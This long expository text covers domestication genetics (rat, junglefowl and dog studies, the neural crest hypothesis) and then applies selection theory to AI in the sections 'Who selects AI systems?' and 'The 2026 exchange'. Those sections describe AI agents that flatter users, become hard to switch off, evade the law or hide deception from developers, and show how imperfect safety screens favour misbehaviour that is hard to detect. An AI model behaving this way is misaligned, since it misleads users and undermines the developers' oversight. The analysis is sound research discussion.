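Traits can also be correlated in an intercross for reasons that aren't genetic. A chick that gets more food may grow larger and become less fearful. Raising the animals together reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because animals in the same pen still have different experiences.

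Gene mapping can help show whether two traits share a cause. The experimenter reads markers along each animal's chromosomes and checks whether animals with different versions of a marker differ in a trait. A region where they do is called a quantitative trait locus. Because an animal's genes are set at conception, its later experiences can't have produced the difference.

Traits that separate in the cross probably had different genetic causes, provided the experiment was large enough to detect a shared one. A correlation has to reach about 0.2 to stand out from chance with 100 animals, but only about 0.08 with 700.

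### Rats bred for tameness and for aggression

The institute at Novosibirsk that bred the tame foxes also bred two lines of rats from wild-caught stock, one for tameness and one for aggression. After more than sixty generations, people could handle and even pet the tame rats, while the aggressive ones fled or attacked, according to Genes to Genomes, a blog of the Genetics Society of America.

Albert, Carlborg and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic architecture of tameness in a rat model of animal domestication*, crossed the two lines and measured 45 traits in more than 700 of the descendants. Two regions of the genome had significant effects on tameness, and both overlapped regions that affected the weight of the adrenal glands, which produce stress hormones. Another region affected whether a rat had white spots but had no significant effect on tameness.

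The adrenal result fits with the same genes influencing fear and the stress response, though neighbouring genes could produce it too. The white spots are more informative, because separate genetic regions are easier to interpret than overlapping ones. A direct comparison of 700 rats should have revealed a region responsible for even 2 per cent of the variation in tameness. The spotting region may still have a smaller effect, but it can't be a major shared cause of tameness and white spots in these rats. Sánchez-Villagra and colleagues add that nobody had established a link between coat colour and behaviour in dogs either, although geneticists know which gene causes white spotting in dogs.

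The first analysis assumed that all the tame rats carried one version of each important gene and all the aggressive rats the other. Heyne, Lautenschläger and colleagues (2014), in *Genetic influences on brain gene expression in rats*, dropped this assumption and found more regions that affect tameness. Many of the versions responsible had evidently not spread to every rat in either line, even after sixty generations. If both lines carry both versions of a gene, knowing which line a stretch of chromosome came from doesn't reveal which version it holds.

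Heyne and colleagues also measured gene activity in the brains of 150 rats from the cross. Hundreds of genomic regions affected this activity, and several of them coincided with regions linked to tameness. The researchers picked four candidate genes from these overlaps.

The rat results may not apply to other species. *A Comparison of Brain Gene Expression Levels in Domesticated and Wild Animals* found 28 genes whose activity in the brain differed between tame and aggressive rats. Only one of them also differed between domestic and wild rabbits, and the changes in rats had no other significant overlap with those in dogs, pigs and rabbits. Selection for tameness apparently acted on different genes in different species, so a side effect that comes from a particular gene in rats may not appear in foxes.

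### The junglefowl intercross

The junglefowl lines in the earlier sections are the other main test. After eight generations of selection for high or low scores in the fear-of-human test, Katajamaa and Jensen took two males and two females from each line and crossed them. These eight founders had 34 chicks. Twelve of those, chosen at random, had 76 chicks, and 38 of those produced a third generation of 134. The experimenters gave 113 of the third generation the same test. These birds averaged 2.53 on the five-point scale, compared with 1.91 and 2.77 for the two lines.

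Several links with fear persisted, but most of them involved only one sex or differed between the sexes:

| Trait in the third generation | Females | Males |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at 46 and 112 days | Calmer birds heavier | Calmer birds heavier |
| Weight at 200 days | No clear link | No clear link |
| Reaction to light flashes on the second day | Calmer birds reacted less | No such link |
| Distance walked in an open arena | Calmer birds walked further | Calmer birds walked less |
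| Calling to announce food, in front of a mirror | Not applicable | Calmer birds more likely to call |
| Cerebrum's share of brain weight | Larger in calmer birds | No link |
| Brain weight relative to body weight | Slightly smaller in calmer birds (p = 0.095) | No link |

The evidence is weaker than the list makes it look. Katajamaa and Jensen made several dozen comparisons, and most of the significant ones had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. With that many comparisons, some would reach that level by chance. The link with weight is the most convincing because it held in both sexes and fits the difference between the lines. But weights at different ages are closely related, so those results amount to little more than one finding.

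The published test statistic for the food-call result may be a mistake. Sixteen males called and 47 did not, and with those numbers the statistic implies a correlation above 0.8 between calling and fear, but the paper describes the correlations as relatively weak.

Weight at hatching gave contradictory results. Among the third-generation females, the calmer birds had hatched heavier. But more fearful parents had chicks that hatched heavier, in both sexes. Fearful mothers may have laid larger eggs, or one of the results may be a fluke.

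The cross was also too small to rule out undetected genetic links. Suppose fear of humans has a heritability of 0.17, as in the early generations, and another trait has a heritability of 0.47. Even with a genetic correlation of 0.5, genes would contribute only 0.41 × 0.69 × 0.5 = 0.14 to the measured correlation between the traits. A sample of two hundred birds would reveal a correlation that small only half the time. Analysing the 47 females and 66 males separately makes detection even less likely.

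The experiment had one line selected for high fear and one for low fear, with no replicates, and Katajamaa and Jensen acknowledge that drift could explain differences between them. Starting from a varied stock didn't prevent the lines from drifting apart afterwards. The intercross solves part of this problem, because an accidental difference would no longer be associated with fear in the third generation unless it was close to a gene for fear on the same chromosome.

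### Brain size and body weight

Smaller brains are among the most widely reported traits of domestic animals, and an experiment on junglefowl seemed to confirm that selection for tameness produces them. *Brain size is reduced by selection for tameness in Red Junglefowl* (Agnvall, Bélteky and Jensen, 2017) reports that after five generations, adults of the fearful line had heavier brains than those of the tame line, both in absolute terms and relative to body weight.

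Five generations later, Katajamaa and Jensen (2020), in *Selection for reduced fear in red junglefowl changes brain composition*, weighed the brains of 18 five-week-old chicks from each line. This time the tame chicks had heavier brains, but their bodies were heavier by a larger proportion, so their brains made up a smaller percentage of body weight. When the researchers included body weight in the statistical model instead of dividing by it, they found no significant difference between the lines (p = 0.92).

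The percentage is misleading because brains don't grow in proportion to bodies. Suppose brain weight rises with the square root of body weight. A chick that is 20 per cent heavier than another then has a brain that is about 10 per cent heavier, so its brain's share of body weight is about 9 per cent lower. Selecting for large bodies would produce the same "reduction" without any change in how brains develop.

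The adjusted result doesn't prove that the lines have equally large brains for their body size, though. The lines differed in weight by roughly two and a half standard deviations, so few tame chicks weighed about the same as fearful ones, and there was little data for comparing their brains at the same body weight.

Gjøen, Cunha and Jensen (2023), in *Selection for Reduced Fear of Humans Changes Brain and Cerebellum Size*, studied 31 adults from the tenth generation and found no difference between the lines in total brain weight. They did report smaller brains in the tame line, but only as a percentage of body weight. The fearful line therefore had heavier brains in one of the three studies, the tame line had heavier brains in another, and the lines did not differ in the third. The birds differed in age and generation, which may explain some of the disagreement, but the combined results are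 poor evidence that tameness shrinks the brain.

The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain involved in movement and in learning about threats, gave more consistent results. It took up a larger share of the brain in tame adults in both the fifth and the tenth generation. The fearful birds had more neurons per milligram of cerebellum and tended to have more in total, although Gjøen and colleagues had expected the tame birds to have more. In the intercross, the size of the cerebellum had no detectable link with fear of humans. The difference between the two lines may therefore have arisen by chance, or the link may be too weak to detect in the 105 birds whose brains the researchers weighed.

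### Mapping the genes in the cross

*Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci* is the 2025 gene-mapping study of the same cross. The researchers read 10,621 markers in second- and third-generation birds, 159 of which had taken the fear-of-human test. They found 14 regions associated with the fear score. Only two met the study's threshold for significance, and the other 12 passed a looser, "suggestive" threshold. Eight of the 14 lay in clusters with regions that affected the size of the brain or its parts.

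A rough calculation suggests that so much overlap is unlikely to be chance. The study lists 31 associations with brain measurements. Even if all 31 were in different places, only about 12 per cent of the chicken genome would lie within 2 million base pairs of one of them. By chance, fewer than two of the 14 fear regions should lie that close, but at least seven do. However, the calculation assumes that all the regions were identified correctly, and some associations may rest on very few birds, since the analysis accepted genetic variants that only five birds carried.

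The birds' measured traits don't show the same pattern. No brain region correlated detectably with the fear-of-human score. Only the cerebellum was linked to any behaviour, and that was in other fear tests. It accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in how strongly chicks reacted to light flashes on the second day.

The same regions of the genome can affect two traits without making the traits correlated. If the calmer variant increases brain size at some of these regions and decreases it at others, the effects cancel out, and selecting for tameness would barely change average brain size at first. A breeder who wants to forecast a side effect therefore needs to know the direction and size of each gene's effects as well as the gene's location.

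The mapping provides little evidence about the link between fear and body weight. The list of clusters includes no region for weight, but the researchers weighed the birds for this analysis at 32 weeks, and the link had disappeared by then.

Many of the genomic regions linked to brain traits overlap with those found in an earlier cross between junglefowl and White Leghorn hens. The researchers interpret this overlap as a sign that selection for tameness repeated part of domestication. They acknowledge that the study's resolution is too low to distinguish pleiotropy from close linkage, or to show whether the two crosses involve the same genes. In more detailed work on domestic chickens, the same group found that linkage was more common than pleiotropy.

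### Play, a difference not yet tested in a cross

Tame junglefowl also play differently. Oscarsson, Gjøen and Jensen (2025), in *Selection for tameness alters play-like behaviour in red junglefowl*, put groups of three or four chicks from the thirteenth and fourteenth generations into an arena on 15 days between the ages of 6 and 53 days. Each half-hour session included a rubber worm and live mealworms. An observer recorded 14 kinds of behaviour, such as frolicking, running with an object and sparring.

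Tame chicks played more overall than fearful chicks. They ran about and handled objects more, but sparred less. Domestic chickens also play more with objects and less with each other than junglefowl do, but they run about less, so only part of the pattern matches domestication.

Oscarsson and colleagues conclude that tameness drives many aspects of domestication, but their comparison can't support this on its own. Like the fox comparisons, it has only one tame line and one fearful line. The two lines also lived in separate pens, so a difference between pens could look like a difference between lines. And animals play mostly when they are relaxed, so a fearful chick may play less in a strange arena without being less playful by nature.

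An intercross could settle some of this, but play is hard to score in individuals because chicks are too stressed to play alone and influence one another in a group (*Individual variation in play in young chickens*, 2026). The paper leaves the genetic mapping of play, in a cross between junglefowl and White Leghorns, to future work.

### The neural crest hypothesis

The crosses test for a shared cause one pair of traits at a time. In 2014 Adam Wilkins, Richard Wrangham and Tecumseh Fitch proposed a single cause for most of the domestication syndrome. Their proposal starts from the neural crest, a group of cells that first appears along the back of the early embryo, where the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord closes. The cells then travel through the body and become many kinds of tissue. *The neural crest cell hypothesis* (Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright, 2021) lists pigment cells,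 most of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, the bone and muscle of the front of the head, parts of the heart, and the adrenal medulla, which is the inner, adrenaline-producing part of the adrenal gland.

According to the hypothesis, breeders who choose the calmest animals are choosing those with slightly fewer crest cells, or with crest cells that travel less well. These animals have a weaker adrenal response, which makes them less fearful. The same shortage leaves patches of skin without pigment cells, shortens the snout, and weakens the cartilage that holds up the ears. Gleeson and Wilson, who reject the hypothesis, note that its proponents compare the result to a mild form of the human disorders that crest defects cause.

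The hypothesis makes three testable predictions. Genes that make animals tamer should also affect their coats and faces. Embryos of tame lines should have fewer crest cells, or slower ones, than embryos of aggressive lines. Genes that control the crest should have changed more in domestic animals than in their wild relatives.

There is some evidence for the last of these. Shepelev and colleagues cite a comparison of 15 domestic species with closely related wild ones. The domestic species had more places in their crest genes where mutations that alter a protein had accumulated unusually fast compared with mutations that don't. This can be a sign of selection for change, but it can also mean that harmful mutations survived, because domestic populations are often small and people protect weak animals. The result favours the hypothesis only if crest genes changed more than other genes in the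 same animals.

*BAZ1B*, one of the genes missing in Williams–Beuren syndrome, looks like a promising link because crest cells need it to migrate properly. The genomic region around it also differs between dogs and wolves, and some variants there are associated with greater interest in people. However, Shepelev and colleagues report that these variants change the activity of several neighbouring genes, including the main candidates for sociability. Dogs' friendliness may therefore come from one of those genes, without involving the crest.

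The rats provide the most direct test of whether tameness and coat share genes, and they count against the hypothesis. *The domestication of the larynx* argues for the hypothesis and cites the rat lines as support because selection for tameness changed their behaviour, physiology and brain chemistry. Those changes show that tameness has side effects, but in the cross the white spots were inherited separately from tameness. The overlap with adrenal weight also gives little support, because most of the gland's weight is in its outer layer, which produces corticosteroids and does not develop from crest cells, although crest cells may influence its growth.

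*Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition* summarises broader objections from Johnsson and colleagues. The traits in the syndrome vary from species to species, and many common ones seem unrelated to crest cells. There is also little direct evidence that any crest gene affects both behaviour and appearance in domestic animals. Brain size is an awkward case for the hypothesis because it is among the most consistent differences between domestic and wild animals, yet crest cells don't form any part of the brain.

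Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch replied that they had proposed a shared type of cell, not a shared gene. In their view, many genes can each slightly reduce the supply of crest cells, and the shortage may have different genetic causes in different species. This explains why species differ and why nobody has found one gene behind the whole syndrome. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. When a gene affects coat colour but not tameness, as in the rats, a defender can say that it acts only after the pigment cells have separated from the rest of the crest.

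A gene that acts earlier, on the whole neural crest, should still affect several of its products. If crosses in many species keep revealing genes for tameness that don't affect the coat, face or adrenal medulla, the reply will look increasingly weak. Counting crest cells in the embryos of tame and aggressive rats would be a more direct test, but it is difficult in mammals.

*Neural crest cell genes and the domestication syndrome* points out that the hypothesis also assumes domestication consisted of selection for tameness, generation after generation. If Gleeson and Wilson are right that changes in breeding and care caused most of the differences seen in domestic animals, crest genes could have changed in these animals for reasons unrelated to tameness. The comparison of 15 species can't distinguish between these possibilities.

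### Dog breeds and breaking a correlation

Dogs can show what happens to correlated traits over a much longer period. In *Behavioural correlations of the domestication syndrome are decoupled in modern dog breeds*, Hansen Wheat, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2019) analysed the behaviour of 76,158 dogs from 78 breeds. If domestication changed whole sets of behaviours together, sociable dogs should also be playful, and fearful dogs should also be aggressive. Both correlations had the expected direction across all the dogs, but they were stronger in ancient breeds, which represent an early stage of domestication, than in modern ones.

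The researchers conclude that the behaviours became less correlated as breeders developed modern breeds. This is plausible, because breeders wanted different combinations of traits, such as a guard dog that is aggressive without being fearful. They would have bred more often from dogs that combined the traits in unusual ways, and over many generations linked genes would have separated.

A correlation can also weaken without any change in its cause. If breeders make a breed more uniform in sociability, differences in sociability account for less of the variation in playfulness. Halving the standard deviation of one trait reduces a correlation of 0.4 to about 0.21, even if the relationship between the traits stays the same. Ancient and modern breeds also differ in history and uses, and today's ancient breeds are not the ancestors of the modern ones. The study therefore compares two groups of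 living dogs and doesn't follow one population through time.

A second study, *Morphology does not covary with predicted behavioral correlations of the domestication syndrome* (Hansen Wheat, van der Bijl and Wheat, 2020), found that white coats, floppy ears and curly tails did not tend to occur together across the 78 breeds. These traits also did not predict how strongly a breed's behaviours were correlated. If one cause still controlled all these traits and behaviours, both relationships should have appeared. But breeders have chosen ears, tails and coats separately for each breed, so they could have erased a connection that existed in the first dogs.

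The dogs suggest that an unwanted correlation need not be permanent, and even a fairly strong one leaves breeders room to select against it. In the earlier fox example, docility and moult date had a genetic correlation of 0.4, so docility accounted for only 16 per cent (0.4²) of the inherited variation in moult date. The other 84 per cent was independent of docility, so the breeder could keep the moult date unchanged by choosing docile foxes that also moulted at the usual time.

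How long she would have to keep doing this depends on the cause. If the two traits have separate genes that lie close together, a few foxes will eventually inherit the docile version of one without the late-moulting version of the other, and they can pass that combination on. If a single gene affects both traits, no such fox will appear, and she would have to offset the gene's effect on the moult with other genes or give up that source of docility.

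## Looking for selection that nobody chose

Two traits can change together without sharing any genes if the conditions animals live and breed in favour both. A caged fox that is too frightened to mate, or that eats her pups, leaves no descendants, however well she scores on the breeder's test. The breeder may then attribute to selection for docility a change in hormones or fertility that life in cages would have produced anyway.

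### Methodical and unconscious selection

Darwin called deliberate breeding for a trait *methodical selection*. He contrasted it with *unconscious selection*, in which people change a population without meaning to. Gleeson and Wilson give the example of herders who kill dangerous males to avoid injury and unintentionally leave a calmer herd. Crops can change in a similar way, because a farmer who sows part of last year's harvest sows only seed that stayed on the plant until harvest.

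Darwin thought that domestication began with unconscious selection, when animals entered captivity or settled near people, and that methodical breeding followed once people noticed they could change a herd on purpose.

Comparing a selected line with a control line can hide this kind of selection. If cages favour calm mothers, they do so in both lines, and the effect cancels out. This helps the breeder measure the effect of her own test, but to measure the effect of the cages, she has to compare the control line with its founders or check whether calmer control animals leave more young.

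### Rats that nobody tried to tame

In the early twentieth century, King and Donaldson bred wild-caught Norway rats in cages for 25 generations to study the effects of captivity. According to Gleeson and Wilson's summary of the results, only six of the 20 wild females bred, and their litters were small. All but one of the wild females seemed unable to suckle their young. The experimenters gave some litters to albino foster mothers to keep the colony going. Rats in the early generations ran wildly around their cages and gnawed the wire.

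Over the generations, females had more litters, heavier pups and longer reproductive lives, until they were more fertile than wild rats. The rats also lost their fear of people, although King made no attempt to tame them. Hooded, piebald and albino coats appeared, and so did a stub tail with fewer vertebrae.

Selection against fear could have been strong at the start. If fear alone had determined which six of the 20 females bred, the selection intensity among females would have been about 1.16, almost as high as in the deliberate selection of junglefowl. Fear was probably only one reason why females failed to breed, so the actual selection was weaker.

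Getting used to cages can't explain the whole change, because rats born in captivity remained fearful for several generations. But calm mothers may raise calm young, and keepers may become better at their work. A fairer test would give pups from newly caught rats and pups from the old colony to the same foster mothers, then compare them as adults.

The coat colours are weaker evidence of selection. The colony descended from very few wild females, so relatives would have mated, and inbreeding exposes variants that show only in animals with two copies. A conspicuous rat also survives more easily where there are no predators.

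### Barn mice and city raccoons

The mice in a 2018 study by Geiger and colleagues lived wild in a Swiss barn. Over the generations, white patches became more common and heads became shorter. *Tracking domestication signals across populations of North American raccoons* (Apostolov, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that mice from a single barn are likely to be related. One barn is in effect one line, and a family with white patches could have left many descendants by luck. Changes in food or crowding could also have made heads shorter.

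Apostolov and colleagues looked for a similar change in raccoons across the United States. They reasoned that city raccoons do best if they tolerate people, because rubbish is a rich source of food. They began with 105,722 photographs from iNaturalist, a website where the public uploads pictures of wildlife. Keeping one picture per contributor left 19,495. Of these, only 249 showed a whole head clearly in profile, 211 from urban counties and 38 from rural ones. They screened the pictures without knowing where they came from. They measured each snout from the tip of the nose to the tear duct and divided this by the distance from the nose to the ear.

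Urban snouts were 3.56 per cent shorter overall. The main analysis used the 172 pictures from 2020 to 2024 and allowed for climate and latitude. Its coefficients imply a difference of about 2.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from almost zero to about 5.5 per cent (p = 0.045).

Other explanations remain possible. Young raccoons have shorter snouts than adults, and a photograph doesn't reveal an animal's age. Soft food during growth can also affect the jaws. Snouts were shorter in warmer places, and cities are warmer than the land around them. But the urban difference was as large as the effect of three climate zones, each spanning 10 degrees Fahrenheit, so warmth probably explains only part of it.

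If city life selected for short snouts, we might expect urban snouts to shorten over time. A version of the analysis that included the year found no clear trend in urban raccoons (p = 0.16), while rural snouts became longer. The researchers didn't interpret this version because its predictors overlapped too much and there were few early rural pictures. The study therefore doesn't show whether snouts have changed over time.

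Apostolov and colleagues see the result as support for the neural crest hypothesis, which attributes the domestication syndrome to a shortage of certain embryonic cells. But they measured neither behaviour nor genes, so nobody knows whether the raccoons with short snouts were tamer. Different food and fewer predators could produce the same result.

### The reproductive disruption hypothesis

Gleeson and Wilson trace the domestication syndrome to four pressures on reproduction that changed in similar ways in many species:

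- *Contests between males.* People decide which males breed, so strength and aggression bring fewer offspring.
- *Female choice.* Females choose among fewer males or have no choice at all, so traits that attracted them lose their advantage.
- *Food and predators.* Regular food and protection favour females that breed more often or outside the usual season.
- *Stress on mothers.* Captivity makes many females infertile or poor mothers, so those that cope with it leave most of the young.

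Unlike the neural crest hypothesis, this hypothesis doesn't depend on selection for tameness. Gleeson and Wilson expect similar traits wherever these pressures change, including in caged rats and in wild island animals, which are often docile. They would also expect some of the traits in foxes bred for aggression, because those foxes live in cages too, and they cite a report that the aggressive line had them.

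Their hypothesis also predicts differences between the sexes and between species. Horns should shrink where males used to fight with them, and calls or colours should change where males used to compete by display. A general shortage of crest cells gives no reason to expect this pattern. If separate pressures changed separate traits, those traits need not be inherited together when the animals are crossed.

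Gleeson and Wilson suggest ways to explore the idea, such as comparing island animals with their mainland relatives, but they don't say which results would refute it. One such result would be that horns shrink just as much in herds where males still fight for mates. Another would be that every tame line developed shorter snouts and no control line did, in an experiment where replicate lines had the same cages, food and mating rules. The shared surroundings couldn't explain that difference. A defender could reply that tame mothers are less stressed, so the experimenters would also have to record breeding success.

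White patches fit the hypothesis poorly, unless protection from predators explains them. Gleeson and Wilson accept that mild neural crest defects may cause some patches, and that genetic links between traits may exist in particular populations. Because the four pressures act differently on each sex and species, the hypothesis can fit almost any set of changes unless researchers predict them in advance.

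In the earlier example, weighting each of the five selected parents by its number of offspring showed that differences in fertility cancelled 2.3 of the 7 units the breeder had selected for. She can do the same calculation for any trait she has recorded, including traits she ignored when choosing the parents.

### Who selects AI systems?

Developers choose which AI systems to train further and release, but customers, budgets and rivals also affect which ones last. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition among companies and armed forces will favour selfish agents. He calls an agent selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to.

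Hendrycks begins with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and unequal copying. AI systems meet all three. He then asks which traits would help an agent spread. Being useful helps, but so does *appearing* useful, for example by telling people what they already believe. An agent deeply embedded in a company's operations will outlast one that staff can easily switch off. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it may earn more for its owner.

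Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Companies decide which models to develop, copy and withdraw, and they have reasons to remove models that seem selfish or deceitful. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication. They don't equate it with safety, because an army could breed AI systems to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

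They also deny that competition must make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safety and regulators demand it. This comparison works best for faults that buyers can see, such as plane crashes. A customer may never discover that an assistant flattered him into a bad decision.

People who control reproduction also don't necessarily choose every trait that spreads. King kept her rats in cages, and they became tame without her intending it. Several of Hendrycks's examples are unconscious selection of this kind. A manager who keeps postponing the replacement of a deeply embedded agent favours agents that are hard to remove, without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich mention that Darwin used unconscious selection to link breeding to natural selection, but they mainly contrast foresighted selection with blind selection, and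 cases like this fall in between.

Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an intelligent agent might hide its selfishness from the developers. They answer that such an agent must already be selfish, so the objection assumes what it should explain. That holds for deliberate deception, but Ofria's digital organisms got past his test without any motive. He noticed and fixed the problem, as Boudry and Friederich would expect of a competent developer.

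### The 2026 exchange over evolvable AI

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels (together "MSS" in Boudry's writing) took up the question in the PNAS paper *Evolvable AI*. They discuss systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment that nobody directs.

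Boudry accepts the distinction but disputes where present systems belong. Müller and colleagues think that methods such as the Darwin Gödel Machine are moving towards an ecosystem. This system repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents produce offspring.

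They also disagree about what developers select for. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that animal breeders selected traits that don't help animals escape human control, whereas developers select for intelligence, which might help AI do so. Boudry points to chess programs, which became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. However, a chess program can only choose moves, so it is weak evidence about agents that can write and run code. The contrast with animals is also too simple, because breeders selected for tameness as well as for milk and meat. Developers can also select for both docility and ability, and the outcome depends partly on how strongly they select for each.

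Boudry quotes another objection, about the number of selectors. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify it, and platforms may prefer versions that hold people's attention or evade filters. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of farmers who bred dogs and crops without a central plan. He argues that because they want different things, they are less likely to produce one selfish type. This argument holds only where preferences differ. Preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as a liking for cheap, fast and agreeable assistants, could push many separate lineages in the same direction.

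Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose 999 agents misbehave openly and one misbehaves rarely, and each round of a safety screen removes 95 per cent of the first kind but only 50 per cent of the second. After three rounds without any copying, the expected number of each kind is about 0.125. The screen has reduced the expected number of misbehaving agents about 4,000-fold, but half of those remaining are now the kind that is hard to detect. If the survivors then multiply, the screen will remove a smaller share of them than it did at first.

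Boudry agrees that this would happen to agents reproducing on their own. He expects a long contest that neither side wins permanently, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He thinks deception is a disadvantage for systems that companies still control, because developers retrain models that show it. The calculation above applies to that retraining too, since developers can respond only to deception they find.

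In July, PNAS published a letter from Boudry and a reply from the three researchers. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry discusses their point that people will have to judge complex AI systems by outward behaviour, because nobody will understand how they work inside. He responds that breeders did the same for thousands of years. That is true, but he and Friederich had noted that such breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

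In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three researchers also argue for the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution can cause deaths too, and gives the suspension of a Covid vaccine as an example.

Both sides think uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, and both want to ban the release of agents that replicate themselves. They disagree about how much control developers keep. Boudry thinks developers have kept control of AI's evolution so far. Müller and colleagues think current methods are eroding that control and that anything less than complete control will eventually fail. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem without measurable thresholds.

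### Listing everything that decides survival

Anyone running a selection programme can check for unchosen selection by listing everything that decides which individuals contribute to the next generation. The intended test is only one entry. The others will usually include some of these:

| What affects survival | What it could favour in foxes | What it could favour in AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Small bodies and appetites | Short answers and little checking |
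| Speed | Early breeding | Stopping at the first plausible result |
| Preferences of keepers or users | Attractive coats | Flattery |
| Ease of testing | Animals that are easy to catch | Skill at tasks with clear right answers |
| Ease of breeding or copying | Tolerance of cages | Compatibility with existing software |

The next step is to measure the traits of concern before and after each stage. Suppose an engineer selects 100 agents for cooperativeness and also scores how frankly they disagree with users, from 0 to 1.

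| Stage | Agents left | Average frankness |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0.50 |
| Met the limits on cost and time | 70 | 0.50 |
| Passed the cooperation test | 35 | 0.49 |
| Received the best user ratings | 10 | 0.38 |

Nearly all of the fall in frankness came from the user ratings, and the cooperation test made almost no difference. If she compared only the first and last rows, she would miss this and might conclude that selecting for cooperativeness makes agents less frank. If frankness has a standard deviation of 0.15 among the 35 agents, picking ten at random would typically move the average by only about 0.04, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a fall of 0.11. To prevent the fall, she would have to change how much the ratings count or what she asks users to rate, rather than rewrite the cooperation test.

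## Selecting populations of learning agents for cooperation

An engineer can put learning agents through hundreds of rounds of selection in one training run and save exact copies of the starting population for comparison. Few experimenters have used these advantages to look for side effects, because most wanted to know only whether their agents would cooperate. Those who measured other outcomes found cooperative agents that defectors could exploit, populations in which a few members took most of the reward, and agents that did well with their usual partners but failed with unfamiliar ones.

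### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the method as a way to tune the settings that govern learning, such as the size of each training step. In its commonest form the loop has four steps:

1. *Train.* Each agent learns by gradient descent, using its own settings.
2. *Compare.* After a fixed amount of training, the program ranks the agents by their recent scores.
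3. *Copy.* An agent in the bottom 20 per cent discards its weights and settings and takes those of a random agent from the top 20 per cent.
4. *Alter.* The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and the agent returns to training.

The score used to rank agents can differ from the quantity that gradient descent improves, so an engineer could train each agent on its own reward but copy the most cooperative ones.

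Jaderberg and colleagues used populations of 10 to 80 agents and found that 20 to 40 agents were enough for consistent improvement. They drew family trees for two of their experiments. In both, every agent at the end descended from a single agent at the start.

The researchers did not look for side effects, so what follows is inference from how the loop works. All of an agent's traits are copied together, so if the best cooperator happens to avoid one corner of the map, its copies will avoid it too. Later training may remove this habit if it lowers the reward, but nothing corrects it if it has no effect on the reward.

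A single agent's habits can also spread fast. In a population of 40, the bottom eight agents copy the top eight in each round. If one agent and its copies always rank highest, their expected number goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40, so they take over in about seven rounds.

Chance alone would also narrow a population's ancestry, though more slowly than selection. One experiment trained 45 image-generating networks for about 200 rounds. Even if the rankings had been pure luck, two networks picked at random at the end would have had only a 7 per cent chance of descending from different starting networks. Luck does affect rankings, since Jaderberg and colleagues note that agents that were lucky in exploring their surroundings spread quickly. Copying these agents helps the population's score, but it also spreads their other behaviours.

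The researchers had a suitable control, a population of the same size that trained without copying. On 15 tasks in a simulated 3D world, copying raised the best agent's average score from 93 to 106 per cent of human performance. They compared only the scores, so the experiment doesn't show what else copying changed.

### Evolving a reward for other agents' success

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used population-based training to produce cooperation in two games. In each game, five agents at a time, drawn from a population of 50, collected apples on a grid. In Cleanup, apples grow only if the agents keep a nearby body of water clean, and cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples, so if the group picks them all, none grow back. In both games an agent could fine another, in which case it lost 1 point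 and its target lost 50.

Each agent learned from the points it earned plus an internal reward. A tiny neural network calculated this internal reward from the earnings of all five players, and its weights evolved. The researchers tried three arrangements:

- Each agent had its own reward network, its success depended on its own points, and it met random partners. These agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without a reward network, and only moderately better in Harvest.
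- The same agents met partners that were about as cooperative as themselves. They scored very well in both games.
- All five players in a game shared one reward network from a separate population, and the program copied reward networks according to the group's total points. These groups scored just as well, even with random partners.

As with the caged hens and the simulated robots, cooperation evolved when selection acted on the group's score or when similar individuals met each other.

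To measure cooperativeness for the second arrangement, the researchers counted an agent in Harvest as cooperative if it earned less than its group's average. An agent that was simply bad at finding apples would also have counted as cooperative, just as a sluggish fox can be mistaken for a tame one.

For comparison, the researchers trained a population with no reward networks. It earned about 0 points in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, which is what a group gets by picking everything as fast as possible. They also recorded fines, how long the apples lasted, and how equally the players shared the points.

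Groups with a shared reward network based on past earnings made the apples in Harvest last much longer than the comparison population did. They also fined each other less than agents with individual reward networks did. Selection on the group's total favours both changes directly, because each fine takes 51 points from the group and stripping the field leaves it with fewer apples, so neither change is a correlated response.

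Equality is a better candidate for a correlated side effect, because players can divide the same total earnings in different ways. In Harvest, equality was very high when the shared reward network used past earnings and lower when it used the players' predictions of future earnings. In Cleanup, equality was lower and less stable, even in groups that scored well. Selecting for total earnings therefore led to different divisions, depending on the game and on whether the network used past or predicted earnings.

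The evolved networks also show apparent drift. The weights that set how much each partner's earnings count ended up at arbitrary positive values. Partners were random, so there was little selection pressure for any particular value.

The error bars in the paper show variation among the agents within a population, not how far two populations trained the same way would differ by chance. The comparison of one tame line of foxes with one control line has the same weakness.

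### Altruists and the agents that live off them

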